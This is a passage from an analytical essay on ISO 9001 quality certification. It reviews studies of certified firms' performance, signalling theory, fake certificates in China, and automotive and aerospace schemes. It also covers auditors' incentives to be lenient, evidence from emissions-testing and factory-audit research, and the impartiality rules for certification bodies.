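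### Sales and survival

Most certified firms are much smaller than these. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001 with a matched group that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among surviving companies, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters.

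The pay results are some evidence against the fear that written procedures lower wages by taking skill and discretion out of jobs. Levine and Toffel also found slightly lower injury rates among adopters, though the total cost of injuries did not fall.

Better survival doesn't necessarily mean better management. If the valve maker's largest customer will buy only from certified suppliers, the certificate may keep the firm in business even if nobody in the factory changes anything. Sales may grow for the same reason. Survival and sales growth benefit the firm and its employees, but some of the business may be taken from uncertified competitors, in which case the economy as a whole gains less than the firm does.

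Sales and efficiency can even move in opposite directions. Lo and Yeung (2018), in *Quality Management Standards, Institutionalization and Organizational Implications*, used accounts up to 2006 from 531 listed American manufacturers to test whether the results of certification depended on when a firm certified. Each additional year before certification was associated with about $45 million more in sales afterwards, against an average of $1.7 billion, but also with a return on assets 0.6 points lower and operating income per employee about $890 lower. Chief executives of the later adopters also received higher salaries and bonuses. Lo and Yeung argue that as certificates became normal, customers rewarded firms for having one whether or not it made them more efficient.

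The estimate for efficiency is probably too large. It implies that a firm certifying ten years later would earn six percentage points less on its assets, but the average return in the sample was only 11.5 percent. Lo and Yeung included the performance of matched uncertified firms in their calculation, but that variable had almost no influence on the result for return on assets. A general fall in manufacturing profits, such as the one in the 2001 recession, could therefore look like an effect of certifying late. The direction of the finding is more believable than its size, since the shrinking sample in Corbett and colleagues' study points the same way.

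### What government inspectors found

Profit is only an indirect measure of whether firms follow their own procedures. *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (Gray, Anand and Roth, 2015) tested this directly in medical device factories, using US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections to measure how well each plant complied with process requirements. These inspections are a much better measure than a manager's opinion or another certificate, because a plant can't choose its inspector or switch to a different one after a bad report.

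Plants that certified early complied better than matched plants without a certificate. Plants that certified late had a smaller advantage. Compliance also declined in the years after certification, despite the surveillance audits.

The decay fits Boiral's account of cramming, since a plant's first certification is usually its biggest effort. It could also have happened at plants that had followed their procedures sincerely, because people leave and products change, and a procedure that was accurate in the first year may no longer describe the work in the fifth. Under either explanation, the auditors' later visits did not keep compliance at its original level.

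The smaller advantage of late adopters is harder to interpret. Early adopters may have wanted to improve, while late ones wanted to satisfy a customer. Allur and colleagues' Spanish survey gives this explanation little support, though it covered only early adopters. Uncertified plants may also have caught up. The FDA brought its own rules for device makers closer to ISO 9001 in a revision that took effect in 1997, so plants without a certificate had to adopt many of the same practices. The standard could then have worked equally well for late adopters but given them a smaller lead over uncertified plants.

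### Firms that used the standard and firms that did not

These averages are consistent with the interviews in which people described staging paperwork for the auditor. Corbett and colleagues deliberately ignored how deeply firms had implemented the standard, so their average includes both enthusiasts and firms that did the minimum. Results also varied widely. One of their statistical tests, which counts only how many certified firms outperformed a similar uncertified firm, implies that about 63 percent of the 147 did, so more than a third did not. Some of those may have used the standard seriously and had bad luck, but many could have complied only ceremonially.

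Naveh, Meilich and Marcus (2006), in *The effects of administrative innovation implementation on performance*, measured how deeply sites used the standard. They invited every ISO 9000-registered site in North America to take a survey, and 1,150 responded, just over 27 percent. Five of the survey's questions covered whether people used the documents in daily practice, whether the system had become routine, whether people regularly ignored it, whether it was an unnecessary burden, and whether people prepared for audits at the last minute, as Boiral's interviewees described. The average score was 3.7 out of 5, and scores varied enough that many sites must have fallen below the midpoint.

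Sites reported the best results with moderately deep use of the standard, and worse results with very low or very high levels of use. The answers came from the sites' own ISO 9000 representatives, so they may be too favourable. Naveh and colleagues also used published accounts to compare the sales, gross margin and profit of 304 companies two years before and two years after registration, and found the same pattern.

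They explain the downward part of the curve by saying that too much procedure gets in the way of work. They cite GCI Secor, a company whose staff decided a year after certification that they had produced far too much documentation and that it was paralysing employees. But this explanation doesn't fit the survey well. Sites scored higher partly by saying that the system was not an unnecessary burden, so the sites at the top of the scale were the least likely to complain of too much bureaucracy. Naveh and colleagues suggest that firms may put extra effort into the standard because they are already struggling, which fits the survey better.

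At the same depth of use, sites also got better results if they had kept adjusting the system after registration, and if managers had treated the project as a chance to rethink how they worked. Naveh and Marcus (2004) had reached a similar conclusion in *When does the ISO 9000 quality assurance standard lead to performance improvement?*, apparently from the same survey. They found that improvement depended on how far an organisation had absorbed the standard and how far it went beyond the minimum requirements, which are all that an auditor checks.

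The survey covered only registered sites, so it can't show whether certification helps on average. Among those sites, depth of use had a correlation of 0.25 with reported operating performance, so it explained only about 6 percent of the variation.

### Did the products get better?

The evidence for improvement is much weaker for product quality and safety than for sales or process discipline. Naveh and colleagues assessed defect rates only by asking the sites' own representatives how much ISO 9000 had improved them. They then averaged the answers with those on quality costs, productivity, on-time delivery and customer satisfaction. Some of the older studies they review reported better products after certification, but Hunt (1997) concluded that ISO 9000 did not guarantee product quality.

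The stronger studies provide only indirect evidence about products. Lower production costs at the manufacturers Corbett and colleagues studied could mean that they scrapped fewer faulty parts, but cheaper materials would lower costs too. FDA inspections are more direct evidence, since a plant that ignores its procedures is more likely to ship a faulty device. Yet a plant can follow every procedure and still make a badly designed device. Levine and Toffel counted injuries among the companies' workers, not among people who used the products.

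Better evidence would come from comparing product recalls, warranty claims or returned goods at certified firms and matched uncertified firms, before and after certification. This would be difficult in most industries. Listed companies have to publish their accounts, and the FDA keeps records of its inspections, but a valve maker, for example, doesn't have to disclose how many of its valves leak.

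## Why did a certificate tell buyers less as certificates spread?

A pump maker that can't see a valve supplier's defect records has to judge the supplier by what it can see, such as a certificate. How much it learns from the certificate depends on how hard it is for a bad supplier to get one. Getting one probably became easier for bad suppliers as ISO 9000 spread, though nobody measured this directly.

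### What makes a credential informative

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the logic for employers, who can't tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Education sets able applicants apart only if it takes them less money, time or effort than it takes others. If it takes everyone the same amount, applicants facing the same reward will all make the same choice about education, and employers will learn nothing from it.

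Spence's numerical example carries over to suppliers with little change. Suppose a buyer would pay 2 for a batch of parts from a reliable supplier and 1 for a batch from an unreliable one, and half of all suppliers are reliable. Without certificates, the buyer can't tell them apart and pays everyone the average, 1.5. Suppose also that a certificate costs a reliable supplier 0.75 and an unreliable one 1.5, because the unreliable supplier has to change nearly everything. If the buyer pays 2 to certified suppliers and 1 to the rest, a certificate brings in an extra 1. Reliable suppliers therefore get certified, unreliable ones don't, and the buyer's experience confirms that certified suppliers are reliable.

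Then consultants start selling a stock manual, and the cost of a certificate falls to 0.4 for unreliable suppliers and 0.2 for reliable ones. Every supplier gets one. The buyer finds that certified suppliers are no better than average and goes back to paying 1.5. But it still assumes that any supplier without a certificate is unreliable and offers it only 1. An unreliable supplier keeps 1.1 if it buys the certificate and 1 if it doesn't, so it buys one. A reliable supplier keeps 1.3. Both kept 1.5 before certificates existed. Spence showed that a requirement like this can persist even though it conveys no information, because no one gains by being the only one to drop out.

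In Spence's example, education doesn't make anyone more productive, whereas ISO 9001 seems to have improved some firms. But a useful credential can also lose its value as a signal. Spence noted that if education raises productivity enough relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it, and it may stop distinguishing anyone. Similarly, if a standard helped every firm, every firm would get certified, though buyers would then have less to worry about.

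In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), Ann Terlaak and Andrew King used eleven years of data on American manufacturing facilities to test whether ISO 9000 worked as a signal. Facilities grew faster after certification, and improvements in their operations did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers, as expected if buyers used the certificate as a signal. This is good evidence that buyers acted on certificates, but weaker evidence that they were right to rely on them. Here too, the growth may have come from customers who simply insisted on a certificate, and customers who know little about a factory may be the most likely to insist on one.

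### Counting the weak suppliers that pass

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 suppliers, half good and half weak, a buyer who picks one at random has a 50 percent chance of getting a good one. If 95 percent of the good suppliers and 20 percent of the weak ones hold certificates, 475 of the 575 certified suppliers are good, so picking at random from the certified suppliers raises the chance to about 83 percent. If 90 percent of the weak suppliers hold certificates instead, only 475 of the 925 certified suppliers are good, or about 51 percent, and the buyer learns almost nothing from a certificate.

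The table adds an earlier stage, at which only 40 percent of good suppliers have a certificate. All the figures are invented.

| Good suppliers certified | Weak suppliers certified | Certificates | Chance that a certified supplier is good | Chance that an uncertified supplier is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 300 | 67% | 43% |
| 95% | 20% | 575 | 83% | 6% |
| 95% | 90% | 925 | 51% | 33% |

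When the number of certificates rises from 300 to 575, a certificate becomes a better sign of quality, because all the new holders are good suppliers. Lacking a certificate also becomes a much stronger sign of poor quality, since hardly any good supplier is now without one. When the number rises again to 925, all the new holders are weak, and the certificate loses nearly all its value. Credential inflation therefore happens when certificates become easy for weak firms to get, not when good firms adopt them widely.

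Even at the last stage, suppliers have a reason to keep paying for certification. Having a certificate raises the buyer's estimate by only one percentage point, from 50 to 51, but not having one lowers it by 17 points. A firm may therefore be afraid to give up its certificate even if it thinks the certificate is worthless as a mark of quality.

ISO's survey can't show which kind of growth took place, because it counts certificates without measuring how good the holders are. An influx of weaker firms could explain why late adopters had weaker results in the American studies, but there are other possible explanations.

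The example also assumes that the buyer knows how many weak suppliers pass. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) examines what happens when buyers are unsure how demanding a standard is, and so have to judge the standard as well as the supplier. If a foundry known for bad castings displays a certificate, the pump maker may conclude that the foundry has improved or that the certificate is easy to get. The paper calls this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him. Because of this effect, a certificate does least for firms that have really improved but still have a bad reputation, even though they need one most.

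In one of their calculations, quality and the difficulty of the standard are each equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale. A label halves the average squared error in buyers' estimates of quality if they know the standard, but reduces it by only a third if they don't. Buyers learn even less when there are several labels, because a buyer who can't tell the hard ones from the easy ones can infer only that the firm has met the easiest standard.

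Harbaugh and colleagues thought their model suited consumer goods best, since industrial buyers have strong reasons to find out what a certificate means. But certification bodies differ in strictness even though every certificate refers to ISO 9001, so an industrial buyer who doesn't know which bodies are lenient has much the same trouble as a consumer in knowing what a certificate means.

### Certificates for sale

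Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral (2019), in *Faking ISO 9001 in China*, looked for evidence of undeserved certificates in the country that holds the most. Between September 2014 and January 2016, they interviewed 40 senior quality managers, consultants and auditors who worked in China or with Chinese suppliers. They distinguished four types of false certificate:

- **Counterfeit:** a copy of a real certificate with the company's name changed.
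- **Unaccredited:** a certificate from a body outside the recognised accreditation system, sometimes with a fake accreditation body behind it. One interviewee described a typical owner as "just a man with a printer".
- **Paper-only:** a certificate from an accredited body to a firm that has little more than a copied manual and some general procedures.
- **Implemented but unused:** a certificate for a fuller system, usually written by a consultant, that nobody in the firm follows. Staff keep up a set of fake records to show the auditor.

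About 70 percent of the interviewees thought counterfeits were a minority, because for a little more money a firm could get a genuine certificate it did not deserve. One interviewee recalled an offer of an ISO 9001 certificate for the equivalent of €6,000. At a fixed price like this, a certificate costs a bad factory no more than a good one, so it does not meet Spence's condition for an informative signal.

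Nearly 90 percent described audits as lax, and about 70 percent said that a certifier might renew a certificate without visiting the factory. A consultant who had sat on a certification body's advisory board said that within a few weeks of opening, the body's Chinese office sent some 700 certificates to the American headquarters for approval, and that headquarters realised they were fake, closed the office and reported it.

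These percentages describe 40 people, not Chinese certification as a whole. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral used a snowball sample, in which contacts lead researchers to further contacts, and people tend to recommend colleagues who share their concerns. Some interviewees also earned their living from customers' distrust, since a buyer who trusted certificates would need a consultant or a private audit less. Two interviewees estimated the share of certificates that were fake, one at 50 percent and the other at 75 percent, but these were personal impressions. The higher estimate counted certificates that broke the international accreditation rules, which is different from forgery.

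The word "fake" is also too broad. Many of the firms Boiral studied in Quebec prepared for the audit and then neglected the system. They come close to the implemented-but-unused type, and few people would call their certificates forgeries. Two of the consultants interviewed about China also objected that an unaccredited certificate isn't necessarily false, because accreditation is voluntary.

A much larger survey by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization was more favourable. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral report that 75 percent of nearly 7,000 company representatives rated the credibility of certification bodies in China as good or very good. They discount this result because respondents may have given the answer they thought proper, and because China's national accreditation body had promoted the survey. Both objections are reasonable, but a survey this large should still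 carry some weight against 40 interviews.

In the same survey, about 7 percent of the organisations had got their certificates within three months of starting work on the standard. Among those certified in the most recent three years, the share was close to 12 percent. Published estimates of the usual time run from 12 to 18 months. Some of the fast firms may already have been well organised, but the increase fits the interviewees' view that certificates had become easier to get.

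False certificates have also appeared outside China. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral list scandals in Kenya, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and an American accreditation body has published cases from Spain, Italy and Sweden, among other countries. These cases do not show how common false certificates are elsewhere, and it would be wrong to apply the Chinese estimates to other countries. The study attributes the problem in China partly to a cultural tolerance of counterfeiting, but its interviews could not test that explanation, which would not account for the European cases.

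### Buyers who went back to inspecting

Several managers told Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral that they had stopped relying on certificates and audited suppliers themselves. One said, "I do not trust the third-party audit". Another audited every supplier equally intensively, certified or not. Confirming that a certificate was real could take days or weeks of calls and emails to the certifier, and even a real one might be undeserved, so visiting the factory was often more useful.

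These second-party audits are the inspections that certification was meant to replace. When customers doubt the certifier, the valve maker is back to twenty inspections a year and still pays for the certificate, because some customers won't consider a supplier without one.

The interviews can't show how many buyers had ever relied on certificates alone. Large manufacturers in some industries had never stopped inspecting, and they had enough buying power to write stricter schemes of their own.

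### Stricter schemes for cars and aircraft

The American carmakers started their scheme before ISO 9001 certificates were common, so it was not simply a reaction to credential inflation. Suppliers had been asking since 1988 for one set of rules in place of three. The carmakers released QS-9000 in August 1994, and it added nearly 60 requirements to ISO 9001, according to Quality Digest. The trade publication WardsAuto reported that the new manual replaced the separate programmes of Chrysler, Ford and General Motors but kept a section of demands specific to each carmaker. One supplier complained that the carmakers "might as well have stuck to their own programs". A General Motors supplier needed 16 further documents, and Ford still required its own Q1 award.

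Chrysler and General Motors set deadlines in 1997 for suppliers to get an outside certificate. Registrars charged between $20,000 and $50,000 per site, usually for three years. Lucas Industries expected to pay about half a million dollars for 19 plants, an average of $26,300 per plant. The full cost was higher because suppliers also had to rewrite procedures and carry out internal audits. WardsAuto's *The Quality Gap* cites a 1997 survey that put the average cost of certification at about $118,000 per facility.

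Suppliers in that survey also reported that their defect rates fell by an average of 49 percent. In a later edition, respondents claimed savings of more than six percent in the first year of certification, or nearly $8 million at an average-sized company (The Auto Channel, 1999). These are suppliers' own estimates in surveys by an industry group that supported the scheme, and the savings look too large to credit to a quality manual. But in another survey, in WardsAuto's *Is QS-9000 Working?*, 54 percent of respondents were unsure about the standard's effect or saw no difference.

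Suppliers that sold to several industries or countries had to meet overlapping standards. The US National Research Council's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (1995) described a capital equipment maker that might need one registration for the US government, ISO 9000 for Europe and another approval for a customer such as Ford, all to largely equivalent requirements. It called this "clearly redundant and wasteful". Even one registration was expensive. In a 1993 survey, North American firms with ISO 9000 certificates reported an average cost of more than $245,000 each, before any surveillance audits, and about half expected to recover little of it. IBM estimated that it had spent $100 million registering its facilities, which already had quality systems and improved only slightly.

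In Europe, the German, Italian and French car industries each had their own standard too. Carmakers and trade associations from both continents combined these with QS-9000 in a common standard, ISO/TS 16949, and took much more control over the auditors. When the 2002 edition came out, Whitmore and Kalogeridis explained that only certification bodies under contract to one of the industry's five oversight offices could issue a recognised certificate. The offices trained and examined auditors and watched some of them at work. The scheme also excluded firms that did not manufacture for the car industry, some of which had obtained QS-9000 certificates. Joe Bransky of General Motors warned certifiers that if their certificates lost their value, the carmakers would look for something else.

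Certification bodies could still be lenient, but the carmakers could now exclude them from the work. One audit could also satisfy several carmakers, though the changeover caused some duplication. From December 2003, a QS-9000 certificate no longer counted as an ISO 9001 certificate, so a supplier that stayed with QS-9000 and also had customers outside the car industry might need both certificates.

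Aerospace suppliers faced even more customer inspections. Sidney Vianna, a manager at the certifier DNV, wrote in 2004 that some suppliers went through more than 50 customer audits a year and employed people solely to arrange them. The industry responded with AS9100, another extension of ISO 9001, with a certification scheme that manufacturers helped supervise. According to the International Aerospace Quality Group's article *Major Overhaul* (2019), the scheme builds on the ordinary ISO and IAF rules. Aerospace representatives also approve and monitor the accreditation bodies, and join them in visiting certifiers' offices and observing audits. By 2004 some certifiers had temporarily lost their right to issue AS9100 certificates.

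The industry also lists certified suppliers in a shared database, so a buyer can check a certificate without contacting the certifier. This catches counterfeit and unaccredited certificates, but the database also lists suppliers that document a quality system and don't follow it. Boeing therefore also sent its own auditors to some certified suppliers to see whether they deserved their certificates. These visits checked the certifier's work, but they also added another customer audit for the supplier.

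## Why did the quality of audits vary so much?

Audit quality varied partly because a certification body can lose money by refusing a certificate, and it has more to lose with some clients than with others. Auditors also differed in training, in how well they knew the client and in how they interpreted the rules. Hardly anyone measured these effects in ISO 9001 audits. The best numbers come from vehicle emissions tests and inspections of factory working conditions, where private inspectors were in a similar position.

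### When does leniency pay?

Suppose the valve maker's auditor finds that nobody has calibrated most of the gauges for two years. This should hold up the certificate. The certification body could insist on that and risk losing the valve maker to a more obliging competitor, or it could record a minor nonconformity and grant the certificate. If the certification body cares only about money, leniency pays when

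L × F > D × P

L is the chance that a refused client leaves, and F is the fees it would have paid in future. D is the chance that someone detects the undeserved certificate, and P is the penalty if they do.

Suppose the valve maker is worth €15,000 in future fees and there is a 50 percent chance that it would leave if refused a certificate. Refusing it then costs the certification body €7,500 on average. If the chance of detection is 1 percent, the penalty has to exceed €750,000 to make leniency unprofitable. A certification body might well lose that much if its accreditation were suspended, but an accreditation body is unlikely to suspend it over one doubtful certificate. If the chance of detection were 10 percent, a penalty of just over €75,000 would be enough.

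Competition raises L because a refused client has more certifiers to turn to. It also tends to push down fees, which lowers F and weakens the temptation, but cheaper audits leave auditors less time to find problems.

Referrals from consultants raise the amount at stake. If one consultant brought in the valve maker and nine similar clients, and might take all ten elsewhere after a refusal, the certification body could lose €150,000 in fees instead of €15,000. At the same odds, the penalty would have to exceed €7.5 million. Weak accreditation has a similar effect by lowering D and P. Only reputation and the law restrain a certifier that has no accreditation to lose.

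The inequality leaves out clients who want a strict audit. A firm that relies on its quality system may drop a certifier that never finds problems, so certifiers can also lose business by being lenient. The inequality also treats the certifier as one person, although the auditor in the factory may not know or care how much the client is worth to the certifier.

### How auditors defended client payment

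*Audit fees and auditor independence* (Dogui, Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria, 2014) draws on interviews with 36 people in Canada who worked with ISO 14001, the environmental standard. They included 15 auditors, managers of certification bodies, consultants, staff of the national accreditation body and a few environmental managers at certified companies. About three quarters thought it normal for the client to pay for the audit, and many pointed out that clients also pay for ISO 9001 certification and financial audits.

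Opinions differed more when the interviewers asked about the effects. About 55 percent, including all 15 auditors, saw no harm to auditors' independence, while about a quarter thought there could be some. Those who saw no harm gave several reasons:

- The contract obliges the certification body to assess the system objectively, and a client that wants to improve has no use for a flattering audit.
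- Other staff negotiate the fees, and an auditor's pay generally doesn't depend on what the client's contract is worth.
- The client pays for the audit, whether or not it gets the certificate.
- Ethical rules forbid favouritism, and the accreditation body can punish those who break them.

A salaried auditor loses little when one client leaves, so the point about pay is partly right. But the auditor's employer loses business, and it decides which auditors to send and whether to grant the certificate. A freelance auditor who drives clients away may also get less work. The argument that the client pays only for an audit applies to the current fee but not to the next three-year contract, which an unhappy client can give to another certifier.

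The critics had few examples. One freelance auditor, who also managed a consulting firm, guessed that registrars stretched the limits of what was acceptable in about 30 percent of cases. Dogui and colleagues noticed that interviewees who readily discussed conflicts of interest in general seldom saw any in their own work. Dogui and colleagues borrow the term "moral seduction" for the way auditors gradually persuade themselves that no conflict exists. They also suggest that the similarity of the interviewees' answers may itself be a sign that fees threaten independence, but auditors who really were independent would have given the same answers. Nearly everyone interviewed earned a living from certification, so their agreement is weak evidence either way.

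The auditors' answers about small clients are more informative because the auditors were admitting to leniency. About 80 percent of all interviewees said a client's size and resources did not affect independence. Yet two thirds of the auditors who discussed the matter said size and resources partly determined how rigorous the audit was, and that small companies got easier treatment. One compared this to giving each hospital patient the treatment their case requires. Others said they sometimes audited small businesses faster because those clients could not pay for an in-depth audit.

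From the inequality alone, we would expect large clients to get more lenient audits, because they pay more and losing one costs the auditor more. About a third of the interviewees did say that large companies could exert this kind of pressure. But a small client's fee pays for less of an auditor's time, and some of the leniency toward small clients was probably due to sympathy. The valve maker may therefore have had a lighter audit than a large competitor, and a buyer can't tell this from the certificate.

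Financial auditing has been studied for longer, and some of the research suggests that client fees do not compromise auditors' independence. Dogui and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Craswell, Stokes and Laughton, which found that auditors who depended more on a client's fees were no less likely to qualify their opinion by stating reservations about the client's accounts. Barkess, Simnett and Urquhart also found no obvious link between fees and lost independence, and DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam reached a similar conclusion about fees for other services sold to the same client. In certification, Ammenberg, Wik and Hjelm even argued that payment by the client made auditors more rigorous. Dogui and colleagues also cite research that contradicts these findings, and the collapse of Enron, which Arthur Andersen audited, made it harder to believe that client fees do not affect auditors'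 judgment.

These results do not transfer easily to ISO certificates. Financial audits are compulsory for many companies, and an auditor who approves false accounts may face regulators and lawsuits, so D and P are probably larger than for ISO certificates. The fee studies also compare auditors who depend heavily on a client with auditors who depend on it less. Clients paid both groups, so the studies can't show what would happen if someone else paid, and an experiment is needed to find out.

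### Competition among emissions testers

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests, from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, to find out whether competition made the testers more lenient. The state fixed the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage could not attract customers by charging less.

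Most stations also repaired cars, and an owner whose car failed the test was 11 percent less likely to come back the following year. A customer was worth much more than the test fee. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year, and about half of that was typically gross profit. If a station did all this work, even a five-percentage-point fall in the chance of keeping the customer would cost it about $55 a year.

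Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, this means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had roughly three times the average effect.

Cars in busy districts might be in better condition, so Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. They also looked at cases where competition should not matter. Some stations tested only their owner's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, and had no customers to lose. Nearby rivals did not make these stations more lenient. Rivals also made no significant difference to the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

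The most convincing evidence that mechanics were cheating comes from a change in the rules between model years. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which stay unset until the computer has checked the engine again. The test allowed two unset indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so the trick was easier with the older cars. Competition raised the pass rate of the older cars but had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. Better maintenance would be unlikely to produce a difference at exactly that model year.

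New stations responded to nearby rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers, and 40 percent closed within a year. A penalty that would ruin an established firm is less of a threat to one that expects to close anyway.

Even so, the number of close rivals explains only a little of the leniency. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20 to 50 percent of failing cars passed fraudulently, while an extra rival accounts for about 1 percent. A station with no rival within two blocks may still have a rival half a mile away, so L is rarely zero. Detection was also rare. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, together fewer than one station in fifty. An average station tested more than 600 cars a year, so the chance of losing a licence over any one car was very small.

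Certification bodies differ from these emissions-testing garages in ways that could make them either more or less lenient. They can compete on price, and some of their clients want to hear about problems, whereas most car owners only want to pass. But an emissions test reads data from a computer, while an auditor uses judgement to decide whether a nonconformity is major or minor, so an auditor's leniency is harder to prove.

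### Who audits, and who pays

Auditors also miss things without meaning to be lenient. In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits. Auditors had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions, weeks earlier. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) recounts this case and examines what influences the number of violations auditors report.

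Short and colleagues used 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether suppliers to international brands followed the brands' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare different audits of the same factory. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

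| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more of the company's courses | About 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No significant difference |
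| The audit was unannounced | No significant difference |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before.

None of these effects is large, but they can add up. Suppose one auditing company could send either of two teams to the same factory. The first is paid by the supplier, is all male, and includes an auditor who has been there before. The second is paid by the buyer, includes both men and women, and has no returning auditors, and its best-trained member has taken seven more courses than the first team's. If the effects multiply as they do in the statistical model, the first team would report about 28 percent fewer violations than the second. Differences between auditing companies would add to this variation.

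The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so the better-trained teams are unlikely to have simply been sent to worse factories. The result on returning auditors also accounts for the general decline in violations from one audit to the next. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look for the kinds of problem they found last time and may grow friendly with the managers. The factory may also have learned what those auditors cared about and fixed it.

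The result on payment is harder to interpret. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews gave no sign that they based this on the factory's record. But a buyer that pays for an audit may take more interest in it and demand more of the auditors. The effect of payment could still be larger in ISO 9001 certification, where clients hire their own auditors. These suppliers had less power over the process, because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit.

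The teams with low counts were probably missing or excusing real violations, since the auditors worked from the same list of yes-or-no questions. This is not certain, because nobody knew how many violations each factory really had, and some teams may have recorded trivial faults that others sensibly ignored.

Auditors in the factory study reported about 0.2 more violations when their visits were unannounced, a difference that could be due to chance. This is unexpected, because more than a third of the people Boiral interviewed in Quebec connected a successful audit with knowing the date in advance. Perhaps several weeks' notice is enough to tidy up records but not to add a missing emergency exit. Records matter more in an ISO 9001 audit, so unannounced visits might make more of a difference there.

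### What the rules on impartiality require

Certification bodies have to meet a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and accreditation bodies assess them against it. The current edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), acknowledges that payment by the client is "a potential threat to impartiality". The kinds of threat it lists include self-interest, self-review (checking one's own work), familiarity with the client, and intimidation, such as a threat to replace the auditor.

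The standard does not ban clients from paying the certification body. It requires the body to identify conflicts of interest, reduce them, and document any remaining risk. The body must consult interested parties when it does this, and no single interest may predominate. It must also review its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its decisions, according to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 5* (2016), a set of slides from an American accreditation body.

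The rules on consultancy are firmer. As IAS summarises them, a certification body may not sell advice on management systems, outsource its audits to a consultancy or market its services as linked with one. An auditor who has advised a client should normally not take part in that client's audits for two years.

What a certification body may sell its clients depends on what counts as consultancy. ISO defines consultancy as taking part in establishing, implementing or maintaining a client's system, for instance by writing its procedures. Training does not count if the trainer gives only generic information. A certification body may therefore sell the valve maker's quality manager a course on ISO 9001, provided the trainer doesn't explain how to fix the valve maker's own calibration records. One of Feltham's complaints in 2001 was that certification bodies sold courses to their clients, which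 the standard still allows. A gap analysis for one client is less clearly allowed, because it is hard to list a firm's shortcomings without hinting at the solutions.

### How referrals can keep to the letter of the rules

The valve maker's consultant may have a connection with the certification body that later audits the company. Under the standard, consultancy from a "body that has a relationship" with the certifier is a significant threat to impartiality, and "a recognized mitigation" is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying the client. This wording allows other mitigations, and it doesn't make clear whether a freelance consultant counts as a body.

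Accreditation bodies had to consider cases in which certifiers' auditors also worked as consultants. *Question 33.1 Impartiality* (2017), an answer from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, concerned several certifiers that used contracted auditors, most of whom were also consultants. It said that a person with their own consultancy company counts as a body, so the certifier should apply the two-year rule "or a similar mitigation". European Accreditation's *Question 33.15 Consultancy* (2017) describes a case in which one of a certifier's auditors carried out a surveillance audit while another was advising the client on the new edition of ISO 9001.

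An ISO committee then took a narrower view. European Accreditation's *Question 37.13 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* (2019) reproduces the committee's clarification that a body is an organisation, not an individual. A certifier may therefore certify a freelance consultant's client without waiting two years, as long as the consultant takes no part in the certification. Having a colleague accompany the consultant during the audit is not normally enough. Together, these answers suggest that the same person doing the same work may come under different rules depending on whether they trade through a company.

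Two freelancers might both advise companies and audit for the same certification body. Suppose one advises a valve maker while the other audits it, and a month later they swap roles at a foundry. Neither audits their own advice, so they can satisfy the rule on personnel. But each knows that the other will soon audit one of their clients.

A consultant and a certification body can also cooperate without a contract. The consultant recommends whichever certifier gave the last client the least trouble. The certifier pays no commission and advertises no link, but it knows how many of the consultant's clients it might lose if it refuses to certify one. The general duty to manage conflicts of interest covers this in principle, but the certifier assesses the risk itself, and informal recommendations leave little evidence for an accreditation assessor to find. We don't know how common such networks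 are.

Banning consultants from auditing altogether would exclude people who often know best what to look for, because they have set up quality systems in the industry. ISO's committee acknowledged that some specialised fields have extremely few qualified auditors, and it allowed other safeguards there after a detailed assessment of the risks.

### One set of guidelines, several ways of auditing

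Certification bodies that follow the rules on impartiality can still audit differently. ISO's guidelines for auditing management systems, ISO 19011, are not mandatory. Sepeng, Lourens and colleagues interviewed managers from certification bodies in South Africa about how they used the guidelines (*Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines*, 2024). The managers had attended the same training in the guidelines, yet they interpreted some clauses differently and wrote different instructions for their auditors.

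Some checklists covered only ISO 9001's requirements and included no technical questions about the client's work. Auditors did not always check whether a procedure produced the right result. Some certifiers skipped a site review when they already knew the organisation. More seriously, the interviews also suggested that some clients offered inducements for certificates, and that some people in the trade saw no conflict of interest in helping a client set up its system and then auditing it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is meant to prevent this kind of self-review.

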